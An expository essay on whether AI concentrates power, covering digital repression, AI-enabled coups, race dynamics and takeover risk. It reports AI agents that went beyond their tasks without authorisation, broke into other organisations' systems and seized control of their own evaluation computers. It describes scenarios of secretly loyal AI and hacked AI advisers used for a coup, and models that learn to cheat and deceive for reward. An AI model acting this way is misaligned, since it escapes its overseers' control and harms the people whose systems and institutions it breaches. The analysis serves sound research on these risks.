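Cambodia shows how hard it can be to separate these causes. After a fraudulent election in 2013, the government briefly blocked Facebook. It created a "Cyber War Team" to monitor the internet in late 2014, and a 2015 law gave the government great influence over telecommunications companies. Frantz and colleagues count 36 protests in 2014 and only one in 2017. But by their own account, the protest movement had begun to fade by July 2014, before the team or the law existed. Security forces had also shot and killed striking garment workers in January 2014, which may have frightened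 people more than the blocking of Facebook did.

Much digital repression is crude. Eritrea and Tajikistan practise more of it than one would expect from experts' ratings of their technical capacity, probably because any government that controls the telephone companies can switch the internet off. A shutdown stops people from organising online but also disrupts banks and businesses, so a government cannot use it every day. Surveillance disrupts the economy less because most people can carry on with their work.

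### Facial recognition in China

China is a good place to study surveillance because local police forces bought similar systems at different times and the government kept records of the contracts. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched almost three million government contracts with 7,837 firms that make facial-recognition AI and found 28,023 purchases by police and other security agencies. One police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

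The economists compared the purchases with 9,267 episodes of unrest that news organisations reported between 2014 and 2020. Where there were about 18 more episodes in a quarter, security agencies signed roughly 0.7 more contracts in the next quarter, compared with an average of 1.7. Purchases rose mainly after the unrest and only slightly before it, which suggests officials were responding to events.

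Something else, such as a local economic boom, could have caused both the unrest and the purchases. Beraja and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only the unrest they could predict from the weather. Thunder or heavy rain may keep protesters at home, but only if people were planning to protest, so the economists combined local weather with whether unrest occurred elsewhere in China on the same day. The estimated effect nearly doubled. However, the calculation involves some random steps, and when the economists ran it 100 times, the median result was much closer to that of the simple comparison. The evidence that unrest leads to purchases is therefore stronger than the evidence for any exact figure.

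Measuring whether the systems work is harder, because police tend to buy them where they expect unrest. A city with many cameras may have more unrest than a city with few, even if the cameras prevent some of it. The economists solved this by looking at what happened when the weather favoured unrest. Such weather increased unrest less in places where police had already bought more facial recognition. They found no similar pattern for facial recognition bought by public bodies such as hospitals, schools and banks, so the result probably does not just reflect wealth or a preference for modern equipment.

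Only about a quarter of the recorded episodes were protests, and the rest were public demands or threats, such as a threat to boycott. The records also depend on news reports, so if surveillance made people afraid to speak to reporters, unrest would seem to have fallen by more than it did. Beraja and his colleagues argue that the authorities have not generally censored news of local unrest, and they found similar numbers in other sources. They do not claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

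They also found that repression helped the industry. Within two years of winning a first security contract in an area with high unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products, an increase of nearly half, including some for commercial customers. One likely reason is that the contracts gave firms access to government data that private companies could not easily collect. Firms also became about three times as likely to begin exporting. A government that buys surveillance technology because it fears unrest can therefore help fund better versions of it, which may make the next protest harder to organise.

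In another paper, on trade in surveillance AI, the same four economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy this technology from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. They found no such pattern in purchases of AI from the United States. Each government that buys a surveillance system may gain power over its own citizens, so a technology can spread to many countries and still concentrate power within them.

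Surveillance may also lead a government to offer people less in return for their obedience. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), the political scientist Xu Xu argues that a dictator who cannot tell opponents from supporters has to keep nearly everyone fairly content, for example by paying for public services. Once the police can identify the few people likely to lead a revolt, it is cheaper to arrest them. Xu compared how Chinese counties changed after introducing digital surveillance with counties that introduced it at other times. He found that surveillance increased arrests of political activists and spending on public security, and reduced the provision of public goods.

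If Xu is right, surveillance can harm people who have never thought of protesting, because they used to benefit when the ruler did not know who might rebel. Farmers who grew cassava benefited in a similar way when tax collectors could not find their crop. But counties did not adopt surveillance at random, and a county that spends more on police may have less left for other things. Xu's evidence fits his theory but does not rule out this simpler explanation.

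### Democracies and autocracies compared

Digital technology's effects on political freedom seem to depend on how free a country already is. In *A Systematic Review of Worldwide Causal and Correlational Evidence on Digital Media and Democracy* (2023), Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues reviewed nearly 500 articles and found that digital media often went together with more political participation and more use of political information, especially in autocracies and new democracies. In established democracies, researchers more often reported less political trust, more populism and more polarisation.

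One reason may be that people in different countries start with different sources of news. Where the state controls television, the internet may be the only place to read about government corruption. People in a country with a free press could already read about it, so they gain less from the internet and may notice its rumours and insults more. The 3G results fit this explanation, because the effect on approval was stronger in countries with censored newspapers and television.

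An important weakness of the review is that most of its articles report correlations, and only a small minority use methods designed to identify causes. Declining trust is also not always bad for democracy. Citizens who discover that their government is corrupt ought to trust it less, and elections let them act on what they have learned.

Elected governments also spy on their opponents. Citizen Lab, a digital surveillance research group at the University of Toronto, found that someone had repeatedly hacked Krzysztof Brejza's phone while he was running the Polish opposition's 2019 election campaign, using Pegasus, an Israeli spyware program sold to governments. The governing party won that election but lost the next one in 2023, and the new government disclosed that the Polish authorities had used Pegasus against nearly 600 people. In China, no opposition party could have won an election and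 disclosed the surveillance. Surveillance in a democracy can still do serious harm before voters find out, and it could do much more if it helped a government stay in office.

### Generative AI as a censor

Most of these studies cover the years before generative AI, which can write text or make images on request. Older automatic filters mainly searched for forbidden words, which Chinese internet users learned to avoid with puns and allusions. A language model can recognise a complaint from its meaning. In March 2025 the news site TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese database with about 133,000 pieces of text for training a model to find sensitive material. Some were about corrupt police or rural poverty. A filter looking for banned words would probably miss one of them, a story built on an old saying that when the tree falls, the monkeys scatter. Nobody has established who built the database.

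OpenAI said in February 2025 that it had banned ChatGPT accounts whose users had asked for help with the code and sales material for a surveillance tool. The users claimed that the tool monitored Western social media for calls to protest in China and passed reports to the Chinese authorities. OpenAI could see the users' requests, but it could not confirm those claims or tell whether any official used the reports.

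Developers can also build censorship into language models. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu, 2026) found that Chinese models refused to answer questions about Chinese politics more often than foreign models did, and gave shorter and less accurate replies. Such censorship may be harder to notice than a blocked website, because someone who receives a short, polite answer may not realise that anything is missing.

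These cases show what developers are trying to build, but they are weak evidence about its political effects. Researchers studying facial recognition can compare hundreds of places over several years, but the evidence on generative AI so far consists largely of leaks, company reports and tests of chatbots. Better censorship will plausibly reduce protest, but Chinese censorship was already effective before language models existed, so the additional effect could be small.

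### Short records and human operators

The best of these studies compare places under governments already in power, over about a decade at most. They can show that unrest rose less in Chinese cities with more facial recognition, but not that the Communist Party would have lost power without it. Comparisons between cities also miss any effect that the whole country shares, such as people everywhere becoming more cautious because cameras are common. Protesters might also avoid a closely watched city and gather elsewhere, in which case these comparisons would overstate how much surveillance reduces unrest.

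Counts of protests and arrests also leave out part of what Pettit means by domination. Suppose a woman stays home from a protest because the police could identify her in the crowd. Nobody has arrested or threatened her, and the data don't distinguish her from someone who is content. The studies may therefore understate the loss of freedom even where they measure unrest accurately.

Surveillance has not made large protests impossible. In November 2022, after a deadly fire in Urumqi, crowds in many Chinese cities demonstrated against the government's strict Covid controls. Some held up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors nothing to search for. The police later used phone records and cameras to trace protesters. But the government abandoned most of the controls within weeks, though the cost of enforcing them and the spread of the virus probably mattered as well.

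Digital tools have reduced the number of people a ruler needs for surveillance. Frantz and colleagues cite an estimate that the Stasi, the East German secret police, had one spy for every 66 citizens, and argue that a modern dictatorship can watch its people with far fewer. A government can also buy the equipment abroad and train a small group of officials to use it. In China, Beraja and colleagues found that police agencies with more facial recognition later hired fewer officers and put more of them in skilled desk jobs.

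Even so, the best-known systems have needed many people. King, Pan and Roberts reported in 2013 that a single Chinese website could employ up to 1,000 censors. In 2017 they estimated that the government fabricated about 448 million social media posts a year, and most of the people who wrote the posts in their leaked sample were ordinary government employees. Someone also has to decide whether a face on a screen belongs to a dangerous person, and then arrest that person. Each of these people can leak documents, take bribes or refuse an order, though few do so when the government seems secure. Digital tools may make such disobedience less likely too, because a ruler can use them to watch officials. Chinese censors, for example, have often left complaints about local corruption online, which helps the central government monitor local officials.

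A government that controls the internet still needs security forces that will obey it when crowds gather. In January 2011 the Egyptian government cut off nearly all internet access for about five days. The protests grew, the army announced that it would not use force against the people, and President Hosni Mubarak resigned on 11 February. Iran's government also shut down the internet during protests in November 2019, but its security forces were willing to shoot. They killed hundreds of people and ended the unrest within days.

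## Would advanced AI concentrate power or spread it?

Rulers still need many people to fight, administer and pay taxes, but advanced AI might do most of that work. Mubarak's soldiers refused to use force, but robot soldiers would refuse only if someone had designed them to. AI might also give ordinary people the kind of expert help that only the rich can now afford. Which effect is larger will depend on who controls the best systems and how much computing power each person has to run them.

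### Rulers who no longer need their people

Dean Ball helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policy and joined OpenAI in 2026 to lead a team called Strategic Futures, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). That August, he opened the team's blog with *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026), an essay on concentrated power, which he considers the most serious long-run risk from AI. Rulers have always needed many people to cooperate. Soldiers and police enforce the law, officials run the government, and taxes on other people's work pay for both. All of these people can refuse to cooperate, or do so slowly, so rulers have had to bargain with them. Ball thinks that autonomous weapons could soon replace the soldiers, that AI could do much of the officials' work, and that governments could raise their revenue from data centres instead of wages. People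 might then keep their vote and all their constitutional rights but have little left to bargain with.

Ball thinks power is badly balanced if any malicious person can easily harm millions, so he does not conclude that everyone should have every capability. He thinks it is also badly balanced if individuals have little control over the tools they use. His model is the founders of the United States, who did not trust written limits alone and also set ambitious officials against one another. He was writing for himself and not for OpenAI, which would be among the companies with the most to gain if governments came to depend on data centres for income.

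In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) work out the economic side of this argument. They expect companies to automate from the bottom up. A firm first stops hiring juniors because AI does the same work for less, then it lays off managers, and eventually its directors need hardly anyone. Firms that don't automate lose to competitors that do. Governments would then collect less tax from wages and more from the companies that own the AI. Governments now recover some of what they spend on schools, roads and honest courts, because educated people in a well-run country earn more and pay more tax. Drago and Laine think this return is a large part of why governments treat people well, and they expect it to disappear.

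They compare this with the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to neglect their people. A government funded by oil has less reason to educate its people. But the results vary widely. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. Oman's sultan expanded public services, and child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's circle kept the money, and infant deaths fell only from 263 per thousand to 109.

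Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, the political scientists who made this comparison, think that autocrats like Oman's share their wealth when they face a credible threat of revolt. Norway avoided the resource curse because it was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil. Drago and Laine also cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. This is some comfort, because several of the countries best placed in AI are established democracies.

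Drago and Laine reply that AI would be worse than oil. An oil state still needs people to run its ministries and fight its wars, and it has to prepare for the oil to run out. Revolt would also be less of a threat to a government with autonomous drones and near-total surveillance. These points are reasonable, but the resource curse is itself in dispute. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over many decades and did not find that growing dependence on oil and minerals made them more authoritarian.

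Citizens could still vote to tax the AI companies and share out the money, but an income from the state would give them less power than a job does. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the institute Forethought, points out in an interview with 80,000 Hours that nobody can confiscate a person's ability to work, although a government can lock the person up. But a government could stop paying a basic income, or seize people's shares in AI companies, without losing anything it needed. In Pettit's terms, people living on such payments would be subject to a doorkeeper, even if the payments were generous.

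Competition between states could make matters worse. Drago and Laine take an example from *Anarchy as Architect* (McInnes et al., 2024). Bronze was scarce, so a small elite of charioteers could dominate a battlefield. Power spread with the use of iron, which was plentiful enough to arm large numbers of foot soldiers. In the industrial era, the strongest states have mostly needed educated and fairly free citizens. If AI ends this need, a country that spends heavily on its people might fall behind one that spends the money on data centres. The handicap could be small, though, because if AI made the economy many times richer, a small share of its output could support everyone.

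All this is still a projection. People in rich democracies kept the vote after mass armies became obsolete, but their governments still needed their work and taxes, so this precedent covers only part of the change. Drago and Laine suggest that the curse would have begun if governments came to rely on AI companies for revenue as heavily as Norway and Saudi Arabia rely on oil. Oil provides about 30 per cent of government revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia, while corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent in the average OECD country (the OECD is a group of mostly rich democracies) in 2022. The curse could take hold without anyone planning to seize power, a process that some researchers call gradual disempowerment.

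### Coups without supporters

A small group might also seize power suddenly. Anyone who wants to do this today needs supporters, though sometimes very few. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) reports that ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana and sixty overthrew the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explains how so few can succeed, using an idea from the political scientist Naunihal Singh. Most soldiers want to avoid fighting their colleagues and to end up on the winning side, so each obeys whoever he expects the others to obey. Plotters therefore seize the radio station and announce that they have already won. Some gather the generals, tell them that everyone in the room supports the coup, and let each notice that nobody objects.

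This rarely works in established democracies, where soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be too. Elected leaders have had more success by removing the checks on their power one by one, as happened in Venezuela. Davidson calls this an executive coup. These leaders also need many people to cooperate, and have to offer an ideology or other justification that supporters can accept.

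AI loyal to a single leader could remove this need. Davidson and colleagues think such loyalty could arise without a plot. Suppose an army buys combat robots in a hurry during a crisis. Its engineers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first. The robots may then carry out an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused. A better rule is hard to write, because heads of state have legitimate authority and a robot often lacks the information to judge whether an order is legal. But officials would probably examine military robots closely, and a president who feared his successors might prefer robots that put the law first.

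AI systems could also be secretly loyal to someone outside the chain of command, and Davidson and colleagues are most worried about the heads of AI companies. An executive could order the company's research systems to build such a loyalty into the next generation of AI, which would pass it on to later generations, until a government bought one for its army. Researchers have already trained models that hide their aims, but this deception is basic and easy to discover. Making a model flexibly pursue a person's interests in unanticipated situations is also much harder than making it misbehave on a particular cue. Auditors might be able to detect secret loyalties if they had equally capable AI and could see the training data, but they would struggle if the company's AI were far better than theirs.

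Plotters would also gain an advantage if they alone could use the best AI for hacking, designing weapons or planning. Companies already use new models internally before the public can. Anthropic, for example, developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet between January and March 2024 and released it in June. Many employees can use a model before its release, which provides some check on plotters. But a company might limit its most dangerous systems to a few people, and once AI did the research, most employees would no longer need access for their jobs.

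Such access could help plotters even if an army still consisted of people. In one scenario from *AI-Enabled Coups*, most officers rely on the same AI adviser. A few senior officers hack it and use it to tell everyone at once that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. The hacked adviser serves the same purpose as Singh's radio station, and may be more convincing because each officer gets the message privately from a source he trusts.

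The Project Prometheus scenario combines these dangers. In 2030 the US government puts all frontier AI, meaning the most capable general systems, under one project and gives its head, Dr Nathan Reeves, very broad authority. Today this step would meet resistance, because Congress would have to fund the project and several rich companies would fight to keep their business. But in 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, so the resistance might not survive an international crisis.

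Reeves then replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. No laboratory could do this now, because each still depends on people who can resign, complain to Congress or talk to journalists. He comes to fear that the Pentagon will misuse the technology, and his private AI adviser suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. Anyone who tried this today would need a lot of skilled technical help, and colleagues would probably notice. The military tests the new systems and finds nothing wrong, because no outside organisation has AI good enough to uncover the loyalty. Today, the military could ask one of several companies with similar abilities to check. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House. American soldiers would almost certainly refuse such an order from a civilian scientist.

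One decision weakens several of these checks, so the story is less far-fetched than it seems if one treats them as separate obstacles and multiplies the chances that they fail. Putting all development in a single project gives Reeves his authority, removes the rivals who could have examined his systems, and leaves the army with one supplier. He also starts out wanting to keep a dangerous technology out of the wrong hands, a motive many people would share.

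The scenario requires AI that can replace nearly all of its own developers and much of an army, and no such AI exists. Davidson and colleagues say that all three of their risk factors depend on systems much more advanced than those of 2025. Their co-author Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that if AI stopped improving now, she would worry about moderate concentration of power but not much about the extreme kind.

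### Could a lead of a few months become decisive?

Reeves could hide what he was doing because he was so far ahead of everyone else. Whether anyone could get that far ahead with AI depends largely on what happens when AI can do AI research. Better AI would then help produce still better AI, and this feedback loop could lead to what researchers call an intelligence explosion.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) supports this idea with growth rates. Human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5 per cent a year. The computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by about two-thirds each year. Together, these are equivalent to increasing computation more than tenfold each year. Improvements after the main training run may add another factor of three, so the best models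 improve each year as if training computation had grown more than thirtyfold. If AI could replace human researchers, total research effort would grow at a rate closer to AI's.

Davidson estimates a 40 per cent chance that, in the first four months after AI research is fully automated, better software alone would bring as much progress as three years at the recent pace. At that speed, nine times the usual one, a company four months behind its rival would lack three years' worth of progress. That is about the gap between GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely write a coherent paragraph, and ChatGPT. The leader could then try to stay ahead by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or sabotaging their training runs.

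So far, however, rivals have caught up quickly. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best models overall. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run it, so its developer cannot easily withdraw it. In 2024 Epoch had estimated a lag of about a year, though with a different method.

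The lead also changes often, but within a small group. Davidson and colleagues report that by April 2025 only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had ever held the top score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. By the companies' own figures, OpenAI and Anthropic took the lead on this test from each other four times between March and September 2024. More organisations now train expensive models. Epoch's records of the costliest models include four organisations from 2000 to 2020 and more than twenty since.

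Companies can catch up with the leading AI developers because researchers change jobs, publish papers and talk to each other. They can also train a model on the answers of a better one. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to the leaders with relatively little computing power. Spies might also spread the technology by stealing a model's parameters.

The four-month estimate probably understates the gap that would matter to someone planning a coup, because it compares only released models, and a company may have a better one that it has not announced. Some open-weight models may also do better on well-known tests than in practical work. More importantly, researchers can carry ideas to a new employer only if they know how the research was done, so less would leak from a company whose AI systems did the research. The data on diffusion are good evidence that nobody has a decisive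 lead now, but we can infer little from them about what would happen once research was automated.

AI already does a growing share of the programming in AI laboratories, but no company has pulled permanently ahead. AI research also needs experiments on expensive chips, so a million AI systems doing research might spend much of their time waiting for results. Drago and Laine fear concentrated power as much as Davidson does, but they expect several AI powers instead of one. They think progress will be slower wherever AI cannot learn from large stores of data or quick digital feedback, and that a shortage of robots will delay changes to the physical economy. Any leader would also have to turn better software into weapons or factories before its rivals caught up, and some rivals may have nuclear weapons.

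### Cheap models and expensive computers

Even if no company pulls far ahead, the cost of the newest models may leave only a few able to compete. Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), found fierce competition among AI developers but saw economies of scale that could concentrate the market later. Training a model is a large fixed cost, while serving one more customer costs little, so a company with many customers spends less on training per customer than a small rival. Korinek and Vipra also worry about companies that operate at several stages of production. Microsoft, Amazon and Google, for instance, sell computing power to AI developers, invest in some of them and build their own models.

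Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest training run would cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027. Development costs for the most advanced models have been growing about 2.5-fold a year. But the computation needed to match any existing model falls by about two-thirds each year, so a newcomer can match the best model of two years earlier with only about a ninth of the computation. Unlike the tomato growers who could not afford a harvester, an AI developer with a modest budget can get a model close to the best by waiting, though waiting does not help if a coup or an attack happens in the meantime.

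Even if prices fell and everyone had the same model, those who could run more copies of it would be more powerful. If a government released the world's best model for free, a local newspaper might be able to run ten copies and a large technology company ten million. The company's copies would be no more capable than the newspaper's, but they would amount to a workforce the size of a small country's population. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between a million and ten billion copies if each needed as much computation as a human brain. The range is so wide mainly because estimates of how much computation the brain does differ by a factor of ten thousand.

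More computing power can also improve each answer. OpenAI's o1 model solved about 20 per cent of the problems in a mathematics competition when it had little computing time and about 80 per cent when it had much more. Hadshar adds that AI would make it easier to turn money into work. An employer who wants a thousand more skilled people has to find, persuade and organise them, and some will refuse certain tasks. The owner of an AI system could buy more chips and make copies of it.

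If citizens and their government share the same AI model, the government's ability to run more copies matters more for some tasks than others. A newspaper may need only one copy to find an illegal payment in a city's accounts, and a million more would add little. But a government that wants to watch everybody, or to search all the software in a country for weaknesses, benefits from each additional copy. A shared model would therefore probably help citizens most with tasks that need only one good answer, while governments would gain most in surveillance and hacking.

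Power might also gather further up the supply chain. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, expects chip suppliers and data centre owners to gain power along with model developers, and warns that Europe could lose some of its economic independence. But different companies control different parts of the chip supply chain. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines that TSMC uses. Each can hold up the others, so a narrow supply chain gives several companies and governments power over everyone else but also lets them block one another.

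Access to the models themselves is already unequal. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos to the public because it could find and exploit software weaknesses without human help. Selected organisations, including Apple, Google and the bank JPMorgan Chase, received access so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. OpenAI later put similar limits on its strongest cyber capabilities. Davidson and colleagues had predicted a year earlier that companies would keep advanced hacking abilities from the public for safety reasons. Nobody has used this access to seize power, but a few private companies now decide which organisations can defend themselves first.

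Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, objects to central control of access to advanced AI. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), he accepts that the technology could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, but he thinks too few people have questioned the assumption that safety requires such control. He does not want openness at all costs, and proposes a shared research commons with enough resources to compete with AI companies.

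If open-weight developers stay about four months behind, restrictions like Anthropic's will give defenders only a short time to prepare, and the companies only a short advantage, before criminals have the tools too. CFG values open-weight models because they prevent power from concentrating, but adds that society needs much stronger defences to live with them. Ball similarly concludes from an incident in July 2026 that decentralisation cannot solve every problem. In that incident, AI agents that OpenAI was testing went beyond their assigned tasks, without their operators' authorisation, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models.

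### Could AI make central planning work?

In 1945, while Russell and Orwell were writing about the atomic bomb, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that central control of an economy must work badly because much useful knowledge is held by people on the spot. A manager knows that a machine is idle, and a shipper knows that a vessel is leaving half empty. No planner could collect all such facts before they changed. Prices make collecting them unnecessary. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people everywhere use less of it, without needing to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal.

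Hayek's argument was about efficiency, but it also gives a reason to expect freedom to last. If countries that leave decisions to many people grow richer than those that do not, competition will favour the freer countries. Kant similarly thought that rivalry between states forced rulers to leave people free to trade.

Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025) that AI could weaken Hayek's case. AI can turn knowledge that used to exist only in people's heads into data that someone else can own, and it can help a central decision-maker process far more of that data. Large organisations might then find it efficient to take decisions that they now leave to local managers or other firms, and ownership of the economy might become more concentrated.

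Something like this has already happened on a small scale in taxi driving, where technology spread knowledge but concentrated decisions. London taxi drivers spend years memorising the city's streets. Satellite navigation gave much the same knowledge to anyone with a phone, and Uber could then assign passengers and set fares from a central system. People without the training could now do the work, but without much of the control that an independent driver has.

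Planning a whole economy would be much harder than what Uber does. Uber plans inside a market, where it can look up the price of fuel and where drivers and passengers can leave if it makes mistakes. A national planner would have no outside prices to copy. In 1967 the Polish economist Oskar Lange claimed that a computer could solve a planned economy's equations in less than a second, but slow calculation was only part of the trouble with Soviet planning. Factory managers also hid what they could produce so that planners would set them easier targets. Cameras and sensors could make this harder, but they would not show what managers might have invented if they had been free to try. Private firms would also use AI to offer more products and change them faster, so the economy would become harder to plan even as the planner's tools improved. Drago and Laine expect prices to survive wherever many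 separate actors trade, even if AI systems do most of the trading.

*Spirals of Delusion* (2022), by Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace, had identified another problem. A ruler who censors the press and holds no honest elections has trouble finding out what people think, and may hope to learn it from AI. But the system has to be trained on what frightened people say and what obedient officials record. If the police have mostly arrested members of one minority, the system will predict more crime among that minority. The police will then watch its members more closely and arrest more of them, and the next version of the system will be trained on those arrests, so the ruler will mistake his own prejudice for evidence.

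Democracies can make this mistake too. In a simulation, Kristian Lum and William Isaac (2016) applied a predictive policing program to drug arrests in Oakland, California. The program kept sending officers to the same poor and mostly non-white neighbourhoods, although survey data suggested that drug use was much more evenly spread. But Lum and Isaac could publish what they found, and residents could vote out a mayor who ignored it. An autocrat who punishes bad news has fewer ways to learn that his system is wrong.

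But a ruler can stay in power despite bad information. During the Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, Chinese officials exaggerated their harvests, the government took grain based on their reports, and tens of millions of people starved. Mao Zedong still led the country when he died in 1976. China's errors eventually helped persuade his successors to allow more private trade, partly because they could see how much richer Japan and other neighbours had become. The ruler of a singleton would have no other countries to compare with their own.

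## What harm can uncoordinated development do?

Countries can learn from one another's successes, but rivalry between countries, and between their companies, can push both to take risks they would not take without competitors. The harm could be sudden, such as a disaster caused by a system that its developers had no time to test. It could also build up slowly, until people have lost their influence over society even though no disaster has occurred.

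### A race that rewards carelessness

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of teams competing to create the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions take time, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score finishes first and uses its system. The chance of disaster then depends only on the winner's safety level. If that level is 0.8, the system has an 80% chance of working and a 20% chance of causing a disaster.

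A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader is ahead of the runner-up by an amount d, and the leader chooses a safety level s. To win, the runner-up must make up for its lower capability by taking fewer precautions, which means setting its own safety just below s − d. Its chance of success would then be about s − d, which is also what the gamble is worth to it. If it lets the leader win instead, it can expect s(1 − e), the leader's chance of success multiplied by the value the runner-up places on a rival's success, where e is the enmity between teams. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile if s − d is greater than s(1 − e), which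 simplifies to s being greater than d/e. The leader can prevent this by setting its safety at d/e, or at 1 if d/e is more than 1, which is the result Armstrong and colleagues give.

With a lead of 0.2, the results are:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

When enmity is 0.5, for instance, the runner-up would have to cut its safety to 0.2 to win. Doing so would give it an expected value of 0.2, the same as letting the leader win, so it has no reason to take the risk. If enmity were 0.2 or less, the leader could take every precaution.

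More competitors make the race more dangerous because the best two are likely to be closer together. If capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, going from two teams to five cuts the average gap between the best two from a third to a sixth and raises the average chance of disaster from 67 to 83 per cent. The danger falls if skill matters much more than risk-taking, since a team then gains little by cutting corners.

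Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can increase the danger. With two teams and the same assumptions, the chance of disaster is only 50 per cent if neither team knows its own capability or the other's. Teams cut their precautions most when they know the race is close, and keep a moderate level when they know nothing about capabilities. This is a problem for anyone who wants AI companies to be more open, because tests that show a system is dangerous may also show how close its rivals are. But secrecy makes it harder for rivals to trust each other enough to agree on limits.

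The percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes that a team taking no precautions will certainly cause a disaster, and that the race happens once and has a single prize. Real companies release many systems, share a market and can learn from small accidents. Still, the teams in the model take large risks even though none of them is indifferent to disaster.

### Did the pauses of 2026 contradict the model?

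OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Anadolu Agency reported that later that month Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. The damage was limited, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano called the harm from such incidents "very small-scale" in BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* (2026).

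Both companies then stopped some of their work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training of its latest models and a longer delay to its largest planned training run, which the company restarted on 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI paused more training in September after further incidents, and the Associated Press reported that the company would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. Neither company had an agreement that obliged its rivals to stop too.

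This is evidence against the crude view that competition prevents all caution, but not against the race model. In that model, a leader takes some precautions unless its lead is zero, and it takes all of them if its lead is large enough or its rivals are not too hostile. A company that is a few months ahead can stop for a few weeks and still be ahead. The incidents had also shown the companies that their precautions worked less well than they thought, so they may have had to slow down just to restore the level of safety they had already chosen.

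A better test would be a company that remained paused even after losing its lead to a rival it feared. The pauses whose length is known were too short for this. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, told Tom Reed in an interview that an agreement among fewer than ten people could probably slow AI development. But he said that the heads of AI companies wanted only measures that others would also take, as one would expect if each feared losing by going first.

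Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, accepts that a race to the bottom is a danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he called for slower progress so that safety work could keep up. Leaders of OpenAI and other companies also made commitments, which experts assessed in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). Amodei also thinks a company can start a "race to the top". In a second essay, he recalled asking new employees to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies then became much more interested in the same practices.

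This cannot happen in the race model, which assumes that safety only slows a team down. If careful companies attract better researchers, they may lose less by being careful than the model implies. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic must stay near the front to have this influence, and so encourages others to race towards superintelligence too. He also doubts that the best current practices are good enough. Both effects could be real, and the pauses do not show which is larger.

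### Christiano's estimate and a reply

In the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. After that, he said, a person trying to stop the AI systems would be as powerless as one trying to stop the US military. Christiano helped invent the training method that made ChatGPT possible, and he was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026. He also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he was speaking only for himself.

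He put the chance of a takeover at "something like a coin flip" if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hoped the real figure was much lower because developers would not go that fast, but thought the risk would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policies. He called any such number a subjective opinion because he had no quantitative model or set of similar past events from which to calculate it.

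Christiano's argument begins with how developers train AI. They reward models for high scores, and a model can sometimes score higher by cheating or deceiving people. Punishing it for this may teach it to cheat less visibly. Christiano thinks the Hugging Face incident followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. The agents even gained control of the computers running their evaluation. However, they did not treat people as obstacles or try to take over completely. Much more capable systems might do both if controlling people were the surest way to a high score.

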